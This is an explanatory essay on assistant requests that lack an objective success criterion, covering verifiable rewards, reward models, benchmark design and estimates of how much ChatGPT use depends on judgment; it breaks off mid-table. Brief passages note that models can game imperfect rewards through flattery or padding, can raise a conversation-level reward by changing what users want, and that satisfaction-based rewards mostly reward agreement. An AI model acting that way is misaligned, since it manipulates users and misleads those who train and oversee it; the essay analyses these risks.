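# Assistant tasks that lack any objective success criterion

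## What an objective success criterion is, and which requests lack one

An objective success criterion is a test of whether a task was done well, with a result that does not depend on what the user or any other judge thinks of the answer. Some requests to AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude have one. If a user asks for a program that sorts a list, anyone can run the program and check whether the list is sorted. Other requests, such as those for career advice or a poem, have no such test for most of what matters about the answer, so people can only read it and say what they think of it.

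The difference matters because developers train assistants to increase a number called a reward. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains the idea with a thermostat that starts with no rule. It earns 1 point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and nothing otherwise. At first it turns the heater on and off at random. Over many trials, the choices that earned points become more frequent, until the heater runs only when the room is cold. Reinforcement learning is this loop of trying, scoring and adjusting. A language model produces several answers to one prompt, each whole answer gets a score, and the training algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. In symbols, if x is the prompt, y the answer and r(x, y) the reward, training looks for the model whose own answers have the highest average r(x, y).

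Training then depends on where the reward r comes from. A verifiable reward comes from a check, such as a match with a known answer or a unit test (a small program that runs another program and compares the output with the expected one). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the domains where such checks exist: mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions with a database behind them, and games. Where no program can do the scoring, developers often use a reward model. People compare pairs of answers, and the developers train a second model on those comparisons to predict how people would judge a new answer. Lambert cautions that the winning answer in a comparison need not be correct, only better than the alternative. Developers may instead use a model judge, which is a language model prompted to grade or compare answers.

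### Why developers like a verifiable reward

Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists five properties that make a task easy to train on: everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of a check closely tracks quality, and solutions are easy to rank by quality. Mathematics with an answer key has the first four, and averaging over many problems roughly provides the fifth.

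Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book about training small models on a few processors, points out that flattery and padding work on a judge that is itself a model but not on a program. Lambert's account of recent practice supports this. Developers who train against a reward model usually add a penalty that keeps the trained model close to its starting point, because optimizing too hard for an imperfect measure makes the answers worse. Many of the teams that trained reasoning models on checkable problems dropped the penalty. Such training can also go over the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times.

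A check can still measure the wrong thing. In one of Verma's own runs, the training score stayed at 0.50 while accuracy on the real test fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. *The Verification Horizon* argues that even in code, where checks work best, every verifier is a stand-in for what a person intended. A verifiable reward is therefore narrow, though accurate about what it checks. For tasks without a check, Verma advises having the model imitate good examples instead of using reinforcement learning, which would optimize for whatever weak substitute the developer supplied. Verma acknowledges that a model trained by imitation can at best match the demonstrator. Developers who want better advice or poems than their examples contain still need some kind of reward.

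### Many answers, expensive answers, and matters of judgment

People call a request "open-ended" for quite different reasons, and it helps to pull them apart.

A task can have many correct answers and still have an objective success criterion. A request for a prime number above 100 has infinitely many correct answers, including 101, 103 and 10,007, and a few lines of code can check any of them. When a task has many correct answers, though, the checker must be written carefully. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026), a guide to writing test tasks for AI agents, describes task writers who build the checker backwards from their own solution, so that it rejects other valid solutions. This is a fault in the checker, and writing a better one fixes it.

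Whether a new drug will work is also a matter of fact. Patients who take it either recover more often or they don't, whatever anyone thinks of the assistant's answer, but finding out takes a clinical trial and perhaps years. Wei's example is a diet of bison and broccoli, which takes one sentence to propose and years to test on a population. Checking every statement in an essay can likewise take longer than writing it. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), which builds a test of how easily models give in to a pushy user, argues that the effort of checking depends on the individual claim more than on the whole task. In a logic puzzle about who owns which pet, one clue may be enough to rule out "the Dane owns the dog", while ruling out another claim requires combining several clues.

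For other requests, success depends entirely on someone's judgment. Lambert prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, from two different assistants, asks which is better, and compares that question with "Who is the president of the United States?" No trial, however long or expensive, could determine which poem is better. A poll of a thousand readers would measure only their opinions, and an objective criterion by definition doesn't depend on opinions.

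Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, gives a formal version of nearly the same division. Let X be the prompt and Y the output the task calls for. The entropy H(Y) measures how uncertain the output is before one has seen the prompt, and the mutual information I(X;Y) measures how much of that uncertainty the prompt removes. The ratio

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

is then a ceiling on reliability that no model can exceed, whatever its size. The shortfall splits into two parts, 1 − R* = δ_r + δ_u. The first, δ_r, stands for information that exists but is missing from the prompt, such as a laboratory result. The second, δ_u, stands for things with no fixed value, such as the taste of the reader or the cultural moment. Arithmetic and fully specified code have neither. Medical diagnosis has only the first, so more tests can in principle close the gap. Creative writing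 and open-ended advice have some of the second, and no added information removes it.

The scheme needs an adjustment for requests with many right answers. A correct program is highly uncertain when counted as raw text, because programmers choose different variable names and methods, so Majumdar treats all outputs that pass the same tests as equivalent. A user's style preferences fall under δ_r, because the user could state them. Some of what looks like taste is thus only missing information, which an assistant could get by asking one question first. As evidence for the permanent part of the uncertainty, Majumdar compares published benchmarks. The best scores on most of the writing benchmarks have levelled off well below the maximum, whereas the mathematics benchmarks that have levelled off did so close to a perfect score. This fits the theory, but graders who seldom give full marks for writing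 would produce the same plateau.

### The café and the poem

Actual requests mix parts that have an objective success criterion with parts that lack one. For example, one user might ask an assistant whether to leave a salaried job and open a café, and another might ask for a poem for a friend's retirement.

Much of the café question is arithmetic. If the rent is €3,000 a month and the owner clears €2 on each cup, the café has to sell 1,500 cups a month to cover the rent, or about 50 a day if it opens every day. The user can check that with a calculator, and can check some other points against the lease and the local licensing rules. The user can find out whether the café will still be open in three years only by opening it and waiting, and even then nobody learns how those years in the old job would have gone. The remaining questions are how much security is worth giving up for work one would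 rather do, and how blunt the assistant should be with a person who has plainly half decided already. Two sensible friends could disagree about these after looking at the same figures, and no fact would show either of them to be wrong.

Parts of the poem can also be checked. A program can test whether it gives the friend's name and years at the firm correctly, and whether it stays within a limit of twelve lines. Lambert describes a class of such constraints, with the example of a goldfish poem in which every sentence must start with the letter g. No program can check whether the retirement poem is funny in the right way or whether it would embarrass the friend at the party. The friend may cry when somebody reads it aloud, but that is a fact about one judge's response to the poem.

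The checkable parts of a request are more useful for identifying bad answers than good ones. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studies checks that test necessary conditions for a good answer, such as the few public tests that come with a programming exercise. Failing such a check is much stronger evidence than passing it. For example, a retirement poem fails if it has the wrong name, but may still be bad if it has the right one. Training can safely penalize the wrong name, but rewarding only the right name and the requested twelve lines will produce poems that meet those requirements and aren't necessarily good.

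*CAPE* (2025) argues that many properties that seem subjective become checkable once somebody specifies enough context, and that only the genuinely subjective remainder needs to be learned from preferences. It cites Su and colleagues, who found that different models largely agree when grading answers in medicine, chemistry and economics against an expert's reference answer. This is plausible for the café, because an expert could list the costs and risks that any competent adviser would raise. It is less plausible for the poem. The user can add that the poem should mention the fishing trips and avoid jokes about age, but each requirement comes from the user's own judgment, and a poem can meet all of them and still disappoint.

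Tasks that seem to have an objective success criterion can also depend on users' judgment. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier for agents that operate a web browser, a field where success seems to be a matter of fact. The verifier was built to answer the question "would a reasonable user consider the task done?" Users differ, for instance, on whether a table booked through one website is acceptable when they had named another.

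### From advice to open-ended research

Advice generally has the same three parts as the café example: facts and calculations, forecasts that can only be checked later, and a judgment about how to weigh one good against another, which has no objective success criterion.

Emotional support has far less to check. Lambert gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One reply curtly tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. The other acknowledges that this sounds stressful, then suggests one quick run-through and some rest. The practical advice is almost the same. If a reply includes a helpline number or a dose of medicine, somebody can look it up, and one could ask the next day how the presentation went. But the user mostly wanted comfort at that moment, and the user or some other judge has to decide which reply comforted better.

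Programs can check formal features of fiction and verse, such as length, rhyme scheme, names, and perhaps whether a character who died in the second chapter speaks in the fifth. Quality has been harder to check. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) reports that older automatic measures counted the word sequences a text shares with a reference text, and missed coherence and originality. Human ratings remain the standard, but human raters agree poorly with one another, so if a panel of readers stands in for the missing criterion, its verdict will depend on who sits on it.

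Brainstorming depends only partly on taste. If a user asks for twenty names for the café, a program can count them, remove duplicates and check whether another business has already registered any of them. The user can often find out whether an idea works by trying it, though testing ideas one at a time takes resources. But the user must first choose which ideas look promising, and there is no objective criterion for that choice.

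Hundreds of things in a long research report on an open question can be checked, such as whether the sources exist and the quotations match them. Many of the report's claims are also true or false, but checking them all would take more effort than anyone will spend. It takes judgment to decide which question was worth pursuing, what the report could leave out, and how well it reads. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) states that no programmatic verifier exists for open-ended prose, and that models that developers optimise without one tend to produce fluent but poor text.

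### What benchmark builders leave out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which developers compare models. Most benchmark builders deliberately exclude requests that lack an objective success criterion. Bercovich's guide grew out of Terminal Bench, a benchmark of difficult computer tasks for agents. Its first requirement is that a program can check the result and will almost certainly catch errors and accept correct work. The guide tells task authors to reject any task with subjective grading, such as "make this game more fun".

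The guide also offers a rough test for whether a task is well specified. Two experts read the description and each writes a checking program, and any solution that passes one should pass the other. The same test can be used for objective criteria in general. Two accountants would write interchangeable checks for the café's rent, while two poets writing checks for the retirement poem would agree on little beyond the name. Bercovich doesn't think a model judge can take over the checking yet. On one hard task, a judge flagged the instructions as insufficient because a test assumed that a person was less than three metres tall.

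Other builders draw the line in much the same place:

- *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) consists of 2,500 very hard academic questions, all closed-ended, with answers that a computer can match automatically.
- *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a collection of research-level mathematics, accepts only questions with a unique, well-defined answer that nobody could guess. It excludes proofs, which are most of what mathematicians produce.
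- *Mind2Web 2* (2025) tests web research with 130 tasks and bars words such as "good", "effective" and "better" from the criteria for an answer.
- SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions, requires a "single, indisputable answer". *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) observes that this rule suits a fact like the founding year of a Colombian town, which stands in a written record.

These are reasonable rules for a measuring instrument. Wei finds that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years satisfy the first four of the five properties, and expects AI to master easily verified tasks first. Benchmarks for writing exist, as Majumdar's comparison shows. But a model's high score on the well-known tests is evidence about its arithmetic on the café's rent and gives almost no evidence about the rest of the reply.

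For the rest, researchers and developers have made five proposals for the reward. The most direct is to use the user's satisfaction, shown by a thumbs-up, a thankful reply or a return visit. Another is to write the standards down, either in a general statement of principles or in a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a rubric as breaking quality into items that a judge can check one at a time. A third is to learn judgment from readers' choices and from good human writing, as *Aligning Autoresearch* attempts with expert authors. A fourth is to delay the reward until the results are known, so that the café owner rates the advice after a year of trading. The fifth would restrain the other four by limiting how far training optimises a multi-turn reward, which is computed over a whole conversation or several, because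 a model can also raise such a reward by changing what the user wants.

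## How much assistant use lacks an objective criterion

How much the choice between those five proposals matters depends partly on how often people make requests of this kind. A strict estimate is about 8% of consumer ChatGPT messages, and a generous one is about 41%. OpenAI's researchers have labelled messages by topic, what the user wants back, whether the message is for work, work activity and whether the user seems satisfied, but not by whether anyone could check the answer. Anyone making an estimate therefore has to start from the topics and judge, for each one, how far a check could settle whether an answer was good. Most of the gap between 8% and 41% comes from those judgements.

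### What OpenAI counts

The newest figures come from the third version of OpenAI Signals, released on October 26, 2026, which classifies a million consumer messages a month from July 2024 to September 2026. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that practical guidance, which covers how-to advice, tutoring, ideas, health and fitness, made up 28.1% of messages in September 2026. Writing made up 21.4%, images and other media 8.8%, and technical help 4.6%. Search Engine Journal puts seeking information, which covers facts, products and recipes, at 20.2%.

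Software labels the messages, and no person reads them. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and Signals uses the same written instructions. A program first removes personal details. A small language model then receives the message, up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation, and a list of 24 labels with examples, and picks one label. The earlier messages give context for requests such as "10 more", which mean nothing alone. The researchers checked the model's labels against human labels on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users of another chatbot agreed to share.

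The labels describe what the user wants done, so they fit the café and the poem awkwardly. The instructions give "Brainstorm names for a new coffee shop" as an example of creative ideation and a speech for Karl's retirement party as an example of personal writing. Poems belong under fiction, so a poem for a retirement party could be labeled as either fiction or personal writing. A question about whether to leave a salaried job has no obvious label. The model might file it under how-to advice, which the instructions define as step-by-step guidance, or under relationships and personal reflection. Open-ended research has no label either, and a long report would probably be filed under specific information or under arguments and summaries.

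The sample has gaps too. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans but leaves out enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI warns that the data probably underrepresent business and technical use, which would make requests without an objective criterion look more common than they are across all of OpenAI's products. Signals also omits minors, people who deleted their accounts and people who refused to let OpenAI train on their messages. People who confide in an assistant have more reason than most to refuse, so leaving out those who refused may make requests without an objective criterion look less common than they are.

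### A narrow count and a wide one

The public Signals files give only the broad topics, so the finer categories come from the 2025 paper, which sampled about 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and June 2025 and classified one message from each. Chatterji and colleagues give some of the shares in their text. Orland (2025), in *What do people actually use ChatGPT for?*, gives several others, and Rediff's *How The World Uses ChatGPT* (2025) gives the rest in whole percentages. The sorting in the third column of the table is an estimate based on the example prompts in OpenAI's instructions.

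| Category | Share of messages (%) | How far an answer can be checked | Counted in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific information | 18 | Mostly | Neither |
| Computer programming | 4.2 | Mostly | Neither |
| Mathematical calculation | 3.0 | Mostly | Neither |
| Data analysis | 0.4 | Mostly | Neither |
| Editing or critique of the user's text | 10.6 | Mixed | Wide |
| Tutoring or teaching | 10.2 | Mixed | Neither |
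| How-to advice | 8.5 | Mixed | Wide |
| Personal writing or communication | 8 | Mixed | Wide |
| Health, fitness, beauty or self-care | 6 | Mixed | Wide |
| Translation | 4.5 | Mixed | Neither |
| Arguments and summaries | 4 | Mixed | Neither |
| Products and recipes | 3 | Mixed | Neither |
| Image analysis and other media | 2 | Mixed | Neither |
| Creating an image | 4 | Mostly not | Neither |
| Creative ideation | 3.9 | Mostly not | Narrow and wide |
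| Greetings and chitchat | 2 | Mostly not | Neither |
| Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9 | Mostly not | Narrow and wide |
| Fiction | 1.4 | Mostly not | Narrow and wide |
| Games and role play | 0.4 | Mostly not | Narrow and wide |
| Other or unclear | 5 | Unknown | Neither |

(The shares add up to 101 because of rounding.)

The narrow count takes only categories in which almost every request depends on judgment:

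3.9 (ideation) + 1.4 (fiction) + 1.9 (personal reflection) + 0.4 (role play) = 7.6%

The wide count adds the large categories in which judgment often decides whether the answer was any good:

7.6 + 8 (personal writing) + 10.6 (editing) + 8.5 (how-to advice) + 6 (health and self-care) = 40.7%

Users of the consumer plans sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, which puts the narrow count at about 200 million a day and the wide count at about 1.1 billion. The three technical categories, programming, mathematics and data analysis, also add up to 7.6%. In that sample, people asked ChatGPT for ideas, stories, role play and help with their feelings about as often as they asked for the code and calculations that are easiest to reward in training.

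Much of the judgment is needed at work. Writing made up about 40% of work-related messages in mid-2025, a category that includes emails and reports as well as poems. About two-thirds of all writing messages ask for changes to a text that the user supplies, such as a correction, a translation or a summary. The result can be partly checked against the original. For example, a checker can see whether an edited letter still has the right dates, but whether its tone is right for the boss is a matter of opinion.

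### The choices that move the result

Creative ideation makes up half of the narrow count and is its most doubtful part, since brainstorming depends only partly on taste. Without ideation, the narrow count falls to 3.7%. Adding greetings and image creation to the full narrow count would raise it to 13.6%, and the table also marks both as mostly uncheckable. The narrow count leaves out greetings because little depends on how well an assistant answers them, and images because the requests at issue here are for text.

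Including editing affects the wide count more than any other single choice. OpenAI's examples of editing include proofreading an article for grammatical errors, which is largely checkable, and suggesting enhancements to a draft speech, which is not. Excluding all editing would lower the wide count to about 30%. The wide count leaves out tutoring, which is nearly as large, because an explanation of derivatives is first of all correct or incorrect. Tutoring could be included because two correct explanations can differ greatly in how well they suit a confused student, and this would raise the total to about 51%.

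Much how-to and health advice, like Wei's diet, has an objective criterion that the developer cannot apply in time. These two categories contribute 14.5 points, and excluding them to count only requests that lack a criterion in principle leaves 26.2%. The wide count, which includes them, better measures how often a developer has no check to train on, although a developer could check some of that advice against a manual.

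A small formula makes the dependence plain. The categories marked "mostly not" add up to 13.6% of messages, and the mixed categories to 56.8%. If p is the fraction of mixed messages in which judgment decides whether the answer was good, then

share without a usable criterion = 13.6 + 56.8 × p

The share is about 28% if p is a quarter and about 56% if p is three quarters. The wide count corresponds to a p of just under one half. More precise topic shares would help little, because the uncertainty about p is much larger. Chatterji and colleagues published labels for 100,000 WildChat messages. To measure p, one could draw a few hundred of these messages from each mixed category and apply Bercovich's two-expert test.

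OpenAI's other classifiers give only rough support. One of them sorts messages by intent:

- Asking, when the user wants information or advice (49% of messages).
- Doing, when the user wants a piece of work produced (40%).
- Expressing, when the user wants neither (11%).

Asking and Doing each include some tasks that have an objective criterion and some that lack one. Asking covers both who was president after Lincoln and what to look for in a health plan, and Doing covers both extracting names into a spreadsheet and making an email more formal. Expressing is closer to a category without objective criteria, because a reply to "I had an awesome day" has almost nothing in it to check. Its share rose from just under 8% in July 2024 to 13.8% in late June 2025, while Doing fell to 34.6%. Some Expressing messages are probably passing remarks, such as thanks at the end of a coding session, so the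 11% cannot simply be added to the narrow count.

Another classifier matches messages to work activities from O*NET, a US government survey of what jobs involve. It assigns 9.2% of messages to consultation and advice, 9.1% to creative thinking, and 8.5% to decisions and problem-solving. The total, 26.8%, falls between the narrow and wide counts. This figure is no more exact than the others, because some of the problems people want solved have checkable answers, but it comes from a different set of labels.

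### Bringing the count up to September 2026

The figures for the fine categories are averages over a year that ended in June 2025. Scaling each one with its topic's share in Signals gives a rough update, assuming the mix within each topic has stayed the same. Writing has fallen from 28% of messages to 21.4%, which lowers the estimates to about 1.1% for fiction, 6.1% for personal writing and 8.1% for editing. Practical guidance has barely changed, so the estimates for ideation and both kinds of advice stay the same.

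The share of personal reflection and role play is harder to update. The five topics with published September figures add up to 83.1%, so self-expression and unclassified messages make up the other 16.9%, up from about 9% in the 2025 paper. If both grew at the same rate, personal reflection and role play rose from 2.3% to about 4.3% of messages, but if only unclassified messages grew, personal reflection and role play stayed at 2.3%. That puts the narrow count for September 2026 between 7% and 9%, and the wide count between 36% and 38%. The wide count falls mainly because people use ChatGPT less for writing.

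The two data sets may not measure quite the same thing, in which case these ranges are too narrow. For mid-2025, the paper puts seeking information at 24% of use, whereas Signals has 18.3% for June 2025. Search Engine Journal found no explanation for the difference in OpenAI's documents. The paper took one message from each sampled conversation, so a quick factual question counted as much as a conversation of fifty messages, which could have inflated the share of look-ups. But in July 2024 the paper's figure was lower than that of Signals, 14% against 16.7%, so sampling can't fully explain the difference. A gap of nearly six points in one topic is a reason to be cautious about the update. The random noise that OpenAI adds to Signals to protect privacy matters less for these worldwide shares, because they draw on the whole monthly sample.

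Some of the change also reflects where people do their work. Technical help fell from 13.5% of messages in July 2024 to 4.6% in September 2026. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that during the first year of this decline, programmers moved to coding agents and to software that calls the models directly, neither of which appears in the sample. The checkable share of consumer chat can therefore fall even if requests for advice and poems don't increase. Restoring technical help to 13.5% and shrinking everything else in proportion would lower the wide count from about 37% to 34%.

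### Comfort, guidance and health in other samples

Estimates of how often people turn to assistants for comfort vary more than estimates for any other use. Chatterji and colleagues contrast their figure of 1.9% for relationships and personal reflection with a 2025 ranking by Marc Zao-Sanders, which put therapy and companionship first among all uses of generative AI. Zao-Sanders collected examples from Reddit, Quora and online articles. People are more likely to post about a chatbot that helped them through a divorce than about one that shortened a paragraph, so such a ranking is poor evidence of how common each use is.

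Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* has better evidence, and its figure for emotional support is more than twice OpenAI's. It draws on a panel of people in the United States who agreed to share their ChatGPT conversations, and its figures cover 65,689 adults and 3.4 million conversations from July 2025 to June 2026. In a report of October 2026, 22% of conversations concern health, including emotional support. Emotional support is the largest kind, at 20% of those conversations, which makes

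0.22 × 0.20 = 0.044, or about 4.4% of all conversations.

Another report from the same project shows how much the method affects the estimate. When a language model names the main subject of each conversation from a list of 28, only 10.2% are mainly about health and medicine. Excluding emotional support lowers the 22% figure to 17.6%, so it explains less than half of the gap between 22% and 10.2%. The rest presumably comes from conversations in which health comes up but the main subject is something else, such as a recipe for someone with diabetes or a letter to an employer about sick leave. A classifier that must choose one label per message will miss these secondary subjects, so OpenAI's 1.9% probably understates how often people bring their feelings into a conversation.

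Claude's users appear to seek personal guidance at a similar order of magnitude. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found it in about 6% of conversations in March and April 2026, excluding questions that seek only objective information. The category covers careers and money as well as relationships, so it overlaps with several of OpenAI's labels but matches none of them.

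Evidence suggests that expressive use is even more common outside the United States. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, a total of 202,590 conversations through February 2026. They applied OpenAI's intent labels and found that Expressing had grown over three years from a few percent of conversations to about a fifth or more in all four countries. The participants were paid online workers, most of them young, so they don't represent their countries' populations. But individual users' expressive use also grew, so the increase is unlikely to come from a change in who was using ChatGPT.

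Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also used a program to group the conversations without a fixed list of topics. The groups included religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan and self-reflection in Brazil. OpenAI's practical guidance topic would include both a question about religious practice and one about symptoms. A doctor could check much of the answer about symptoms, but no comparable authority could settle the religious question for believers who disagree. The table sorts whole categories, so it cannot show such differences within them.

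### Why three quarters of WildChat queries is a different quantity

Infinity-Chat, a collection of open-ended requests, gives a much higher number. Of the 34,887 queries left after filtering WildChat, 26,070, or 75%, were found to have several valid answers. A program can check the answers to many such requests, such as one for a prime number above 100, so 75% is not the share that lacks an objective criterion.

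The 75% is more useful as an upper limit. A request whose success depends on taste will almost always have more than one acceptable answer, so the requests that lack a criterion should be a subset of those with several acceptable answers. The table gives another upper limit, 70.4%, if we count every mixed message as a matter of judgment. The two figures are close, but this means little because they describe different people and different selections of messages. The Infinity-Chat figure applies to filtered queries, and the filtering may have removed the short factual questions that are common in everyday use.

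WildChat also skews towards technical people because its users chose a non-standard interface, as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) compares Australian conversations in WildChat with OpenAI Signals and finds more writing and self-expression in WildChat and less practical guidance. Even with a perfect definition of tasks that lack an objective criterion, their share in WildChat could therefore differ considerably from their share in ChatGPT.

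### Messages, tokens, hours and revenue

All these studies count either messages or conversations, and the choice can change a task's measured share. The market research firm MFour reports an average of 13.2 messages per ChatGPT conversation in its own panel. Suppose that 4 conversations in 100 are for emotional support and have 30 messages each, while the other 96 average 12.5 (both lengths are invented for this example). The overall average is then 13.2, and emotional support makes up 4% of conversations but 9% of messages (120 out of 1,320). If emotional support conversations are shorter than average, their share of messages is smaller than their share of conversations.

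The choice of assistant can affect the estimate more than the choice of unit. Programming made up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages in the 2025 paper, which cites an Anthropic study from earlier that year where it made up 33% of work-related Claude conversations. Chatterji and colleagues attribute the gap partly to different users and partly to the Anthropic study including only conversations that might involve an occupational task. Both numbers predate much of the growth in coding agents. If technical help made up a third of messages and everything else kept its relative proportions from September 2026, the wide count would drop from 37% to about 26%.

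Counting tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, would make the share of use without an objective criterion much lower still. A reply to someone who has just been through a break-up may take a few hundred tokens. A coding agent repeatedly reads files, writes changes and runs tests in response to a single request. If 1 request in 100 starts an agent that uses 50,000 tokens, and the other 99 use 500 each, the agent uses about half of all the tokens. These numbers are also made up, but the imbalance doesn't require extreme ones. Measured by tokens, an assistant could seem to be used mainly for checkable work even if most of its users want something else.

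Measuring use by the user's hours instead of tokens would probably shift the balance back toward tasks without an objective criterion. A person may spend an evening on role play or talking about a marriage, whereas someone who hands a bug to an agent can do other things while it runs. An hour of the user's attention is also closer to what matters for their wellbeing than a token is.

Revenue is the hardest to assign to particular tasks, because a subscriber pays the same monthly fee for a sonnet as for a spreadsheet formula. Orland also mentions reports that only a small minority of ChatGPT's users pay at all. Businesses that build on a model usually pay by the token, so they spend most on long jobs, which are mostly technical. A developer that set its training priorities by revenue would therefore tend to put code first, while one that set them by number of messages would have to give much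 more weight to advice and writing.

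## The view that the user's satisfaction should be the reward

A user who wants a retirement poem for a friend knows things nobody else does, such as what makes the friend laugh and who will be at the party. The user also has to read the poem aloud and will be embarrassed if it falls flat. Nobody else has any authority on whether the poem pleased the user. A stranger may have better taste, but can't show that the user was wrong to like it. On this view, using any other judge is paternalistic, because the assistant then learns to give people what somebody else thinks they should want.

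The last of these reasons applies to some requests better than others. The user's approval is part of what makes the poem a success, but it is only poor evidence that the arithmetic on the café's rent is right. The other two reasons also apply to the café, since the user knows their own savings and tolerance for risk and will live with the outcome.

Researchers at Meta have defended versions of this view. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) object to the usual practice of paying annotators to compare answers according to a developer's guidelines. They argue that such training serves preferences defined by researchers rather than the users, "the people who matter most". In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) add that annotators judge answers out of context, and that collecting more labels requires a larger budget,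 whereas conversations accumulate as people use the assistant.

Jin and colleagues also argue for personalisation. They summarised the past conversations of 5,000 users in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and looked for settled preferences. About 60% of these users preferred expert-level answers, while 24% wanted answers a beginner could follow. Half wanted full background and 36% wanted brevity. A single standard set to suit the larger group would give more than a third of these users longer answers than they like.

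### From a reaction to a number

Satisfaction is a state of mind, so a developer has to infer it from something the user does. An explicit signal is a rating that the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up. An implicit signal is something the user does for another reason, such as thanking the assistant, asking for a change or coming back the next day. (The terms vary. Han and colleagues call a heart reaction implicit, although a user has to press and hold a message to leave one.)

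Explicit ratings are the easiest to convert into a reward. An answer with a heart counts as 1 and an answer without one counts as 0. The 0 is ambiguous because the user may have disliked the answer, or liked it but not clicked the heart.

Researchers met this problem before ChatGPT existed. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019) describes a chatbot whose testers had instructions to vote on its replies and still voted too seldom to train on. The researchers therefore scored the sentiment of what the testers typed. *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains the conversion. A model estimates how well various emojis fit the user's message, each emoji has a positive or negative weight, and the score is the weighted sum:

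sentiment = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + ...

To take invented numbers, if a message scores 0.7 for a laughing face and 0.3 for a crying face, and the faces have weights of 1 and −1, its sentiment is 0.4. Another reward depended on whether the happiest point of the conversation came after the unhappiest. The users' sentiment and laughter each had a weight of 0.10 in the total reward, and both scores correlated with the votes that users did cast. Of the rewards tried in the 2019 experiments, sentiment produced the best chatbot. The trained chatbots also became polite, supportive and cheerful, which led people to write happier messages.

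*WildReward* (2026) trains a reward model on grades that a language model gives to the user's next message. "Great point! What about the dynamic case?" earns a 4, and only explicit satisfaction earns a 5. "Okay, next question" is a neutral 3. For such unclear messages, the grader may raise the grade to 4 if the assistant's answer is good or lower it to 1 if the answer is poor. The grade can then depend on the language model's judgment instead of the user's, which people who want the user to decide were hoping to avoid.

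A request for a change, such as "shorter, please", contains more information than a grade because it also shows what was wrong. Return visits contain less. Han and colleagues counted new users of the chatbot Meta AI as retained if they were active between 8 and 14 days after their first day. Users whose share of first-day answers with a heart was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being retained. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, and people who already like chatbots may both give more hearts and come back more often.

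The last step is to train a reward model to predict the signal. This model can then score any answer, including the thousands that the assistant generates during training and no user sees.

### Most answers get no reaction

These signals are rare or faint. About 0.1% of Meta AI's messages received a heart. In WildChat, Jin and colleagues classified 1.25% of user messages as praise or satisfaction. A working paper from Rutgers University's ChatGPT panel study found a reaction of any kind in 19% of conversations about politics. Users asked for evidence in 0.22% of these conversations and brought in an outside source in 0.36%. In 80% of the disputes, the user asserted a view they already held. A reward built from these reactions would mostly measure whether an answer agreed with the user, even where the facts were available.

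OpenAI has tried to measure satisfaction across all of ChatGPT. Chatterji and colleagues describe an interaction-quality classifier, a language model that labels the user's next message as good, bad or unknown according to the satisfaction it expresses. OpenAI has not published the classifier's instructions. In late 2024 good interactions were about three times as common as bad ones, and by July 2025 they were more than four times as common. Self-expression, the topic that includes chitchat, personal reflection and role play, had more than seven good interactions for every bad one. The ratio was 2.7 for technical help and 1.7 for images and other media.

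Self-expression could have the higher ratio even if ChatGPT were worse at comfort than at code. Someone whose program crashes finds out within a minute and complains, but a person who receives mediocre comfort may never know that a better reply was possible. People also tend to be polite to a listener they are confiding in.

The labels are also unreliable. Chatterji and colleagues compared them with human annotators' judgments of 149 messages using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.14 between the classifier and the annotators' most common label, and only 0.20 among the annotators themselves, though they saw the user's message without the assistant's answer. The classifier that separates work from other use reached 0.83.

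As another test, the researchers collected roughly 60,000 cases in which a user gave an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and then sent another message. After a thumbs-up, the classifier was 9.5 times as likely to label the next message good as bad, while after a thumbs-down the two labels were about equally likely. Thumbs-down made up 14% of all ratings but about half of those followed by a message labelled unknown. It seems that dissatisfied users often move on without saying anything a classifier can recognise. A developer who treats those messages as neutral, or drops them, loses a good part of the evidence that an answer failed.

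### Training on hearts

Han and colleagues tested the view most directly, by training a model on real users' reactions and then giving it to real users. They took a million answers from Meta AI conversations and repeated the ones with hearts until these made up 10% of the data, about a hundred times their natural share. They then trained a reward model to predict, from up to ten turns of conversation, whether an answer would receive a heart. The average score it gave each of ten earlier chatbot versions on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with that version's heart rate. But nobody had trained those versions to attract hearts, so the correlation doesn't show how well the score predicts heart rates once a model is trained to raise it.

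The researchers next trained three versions of a Llama model. All three had rewards for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (weighted 0.3), based on annotators' judgments, but the weight on predicted hearts differed. Each version then answered at least a million live prompts.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
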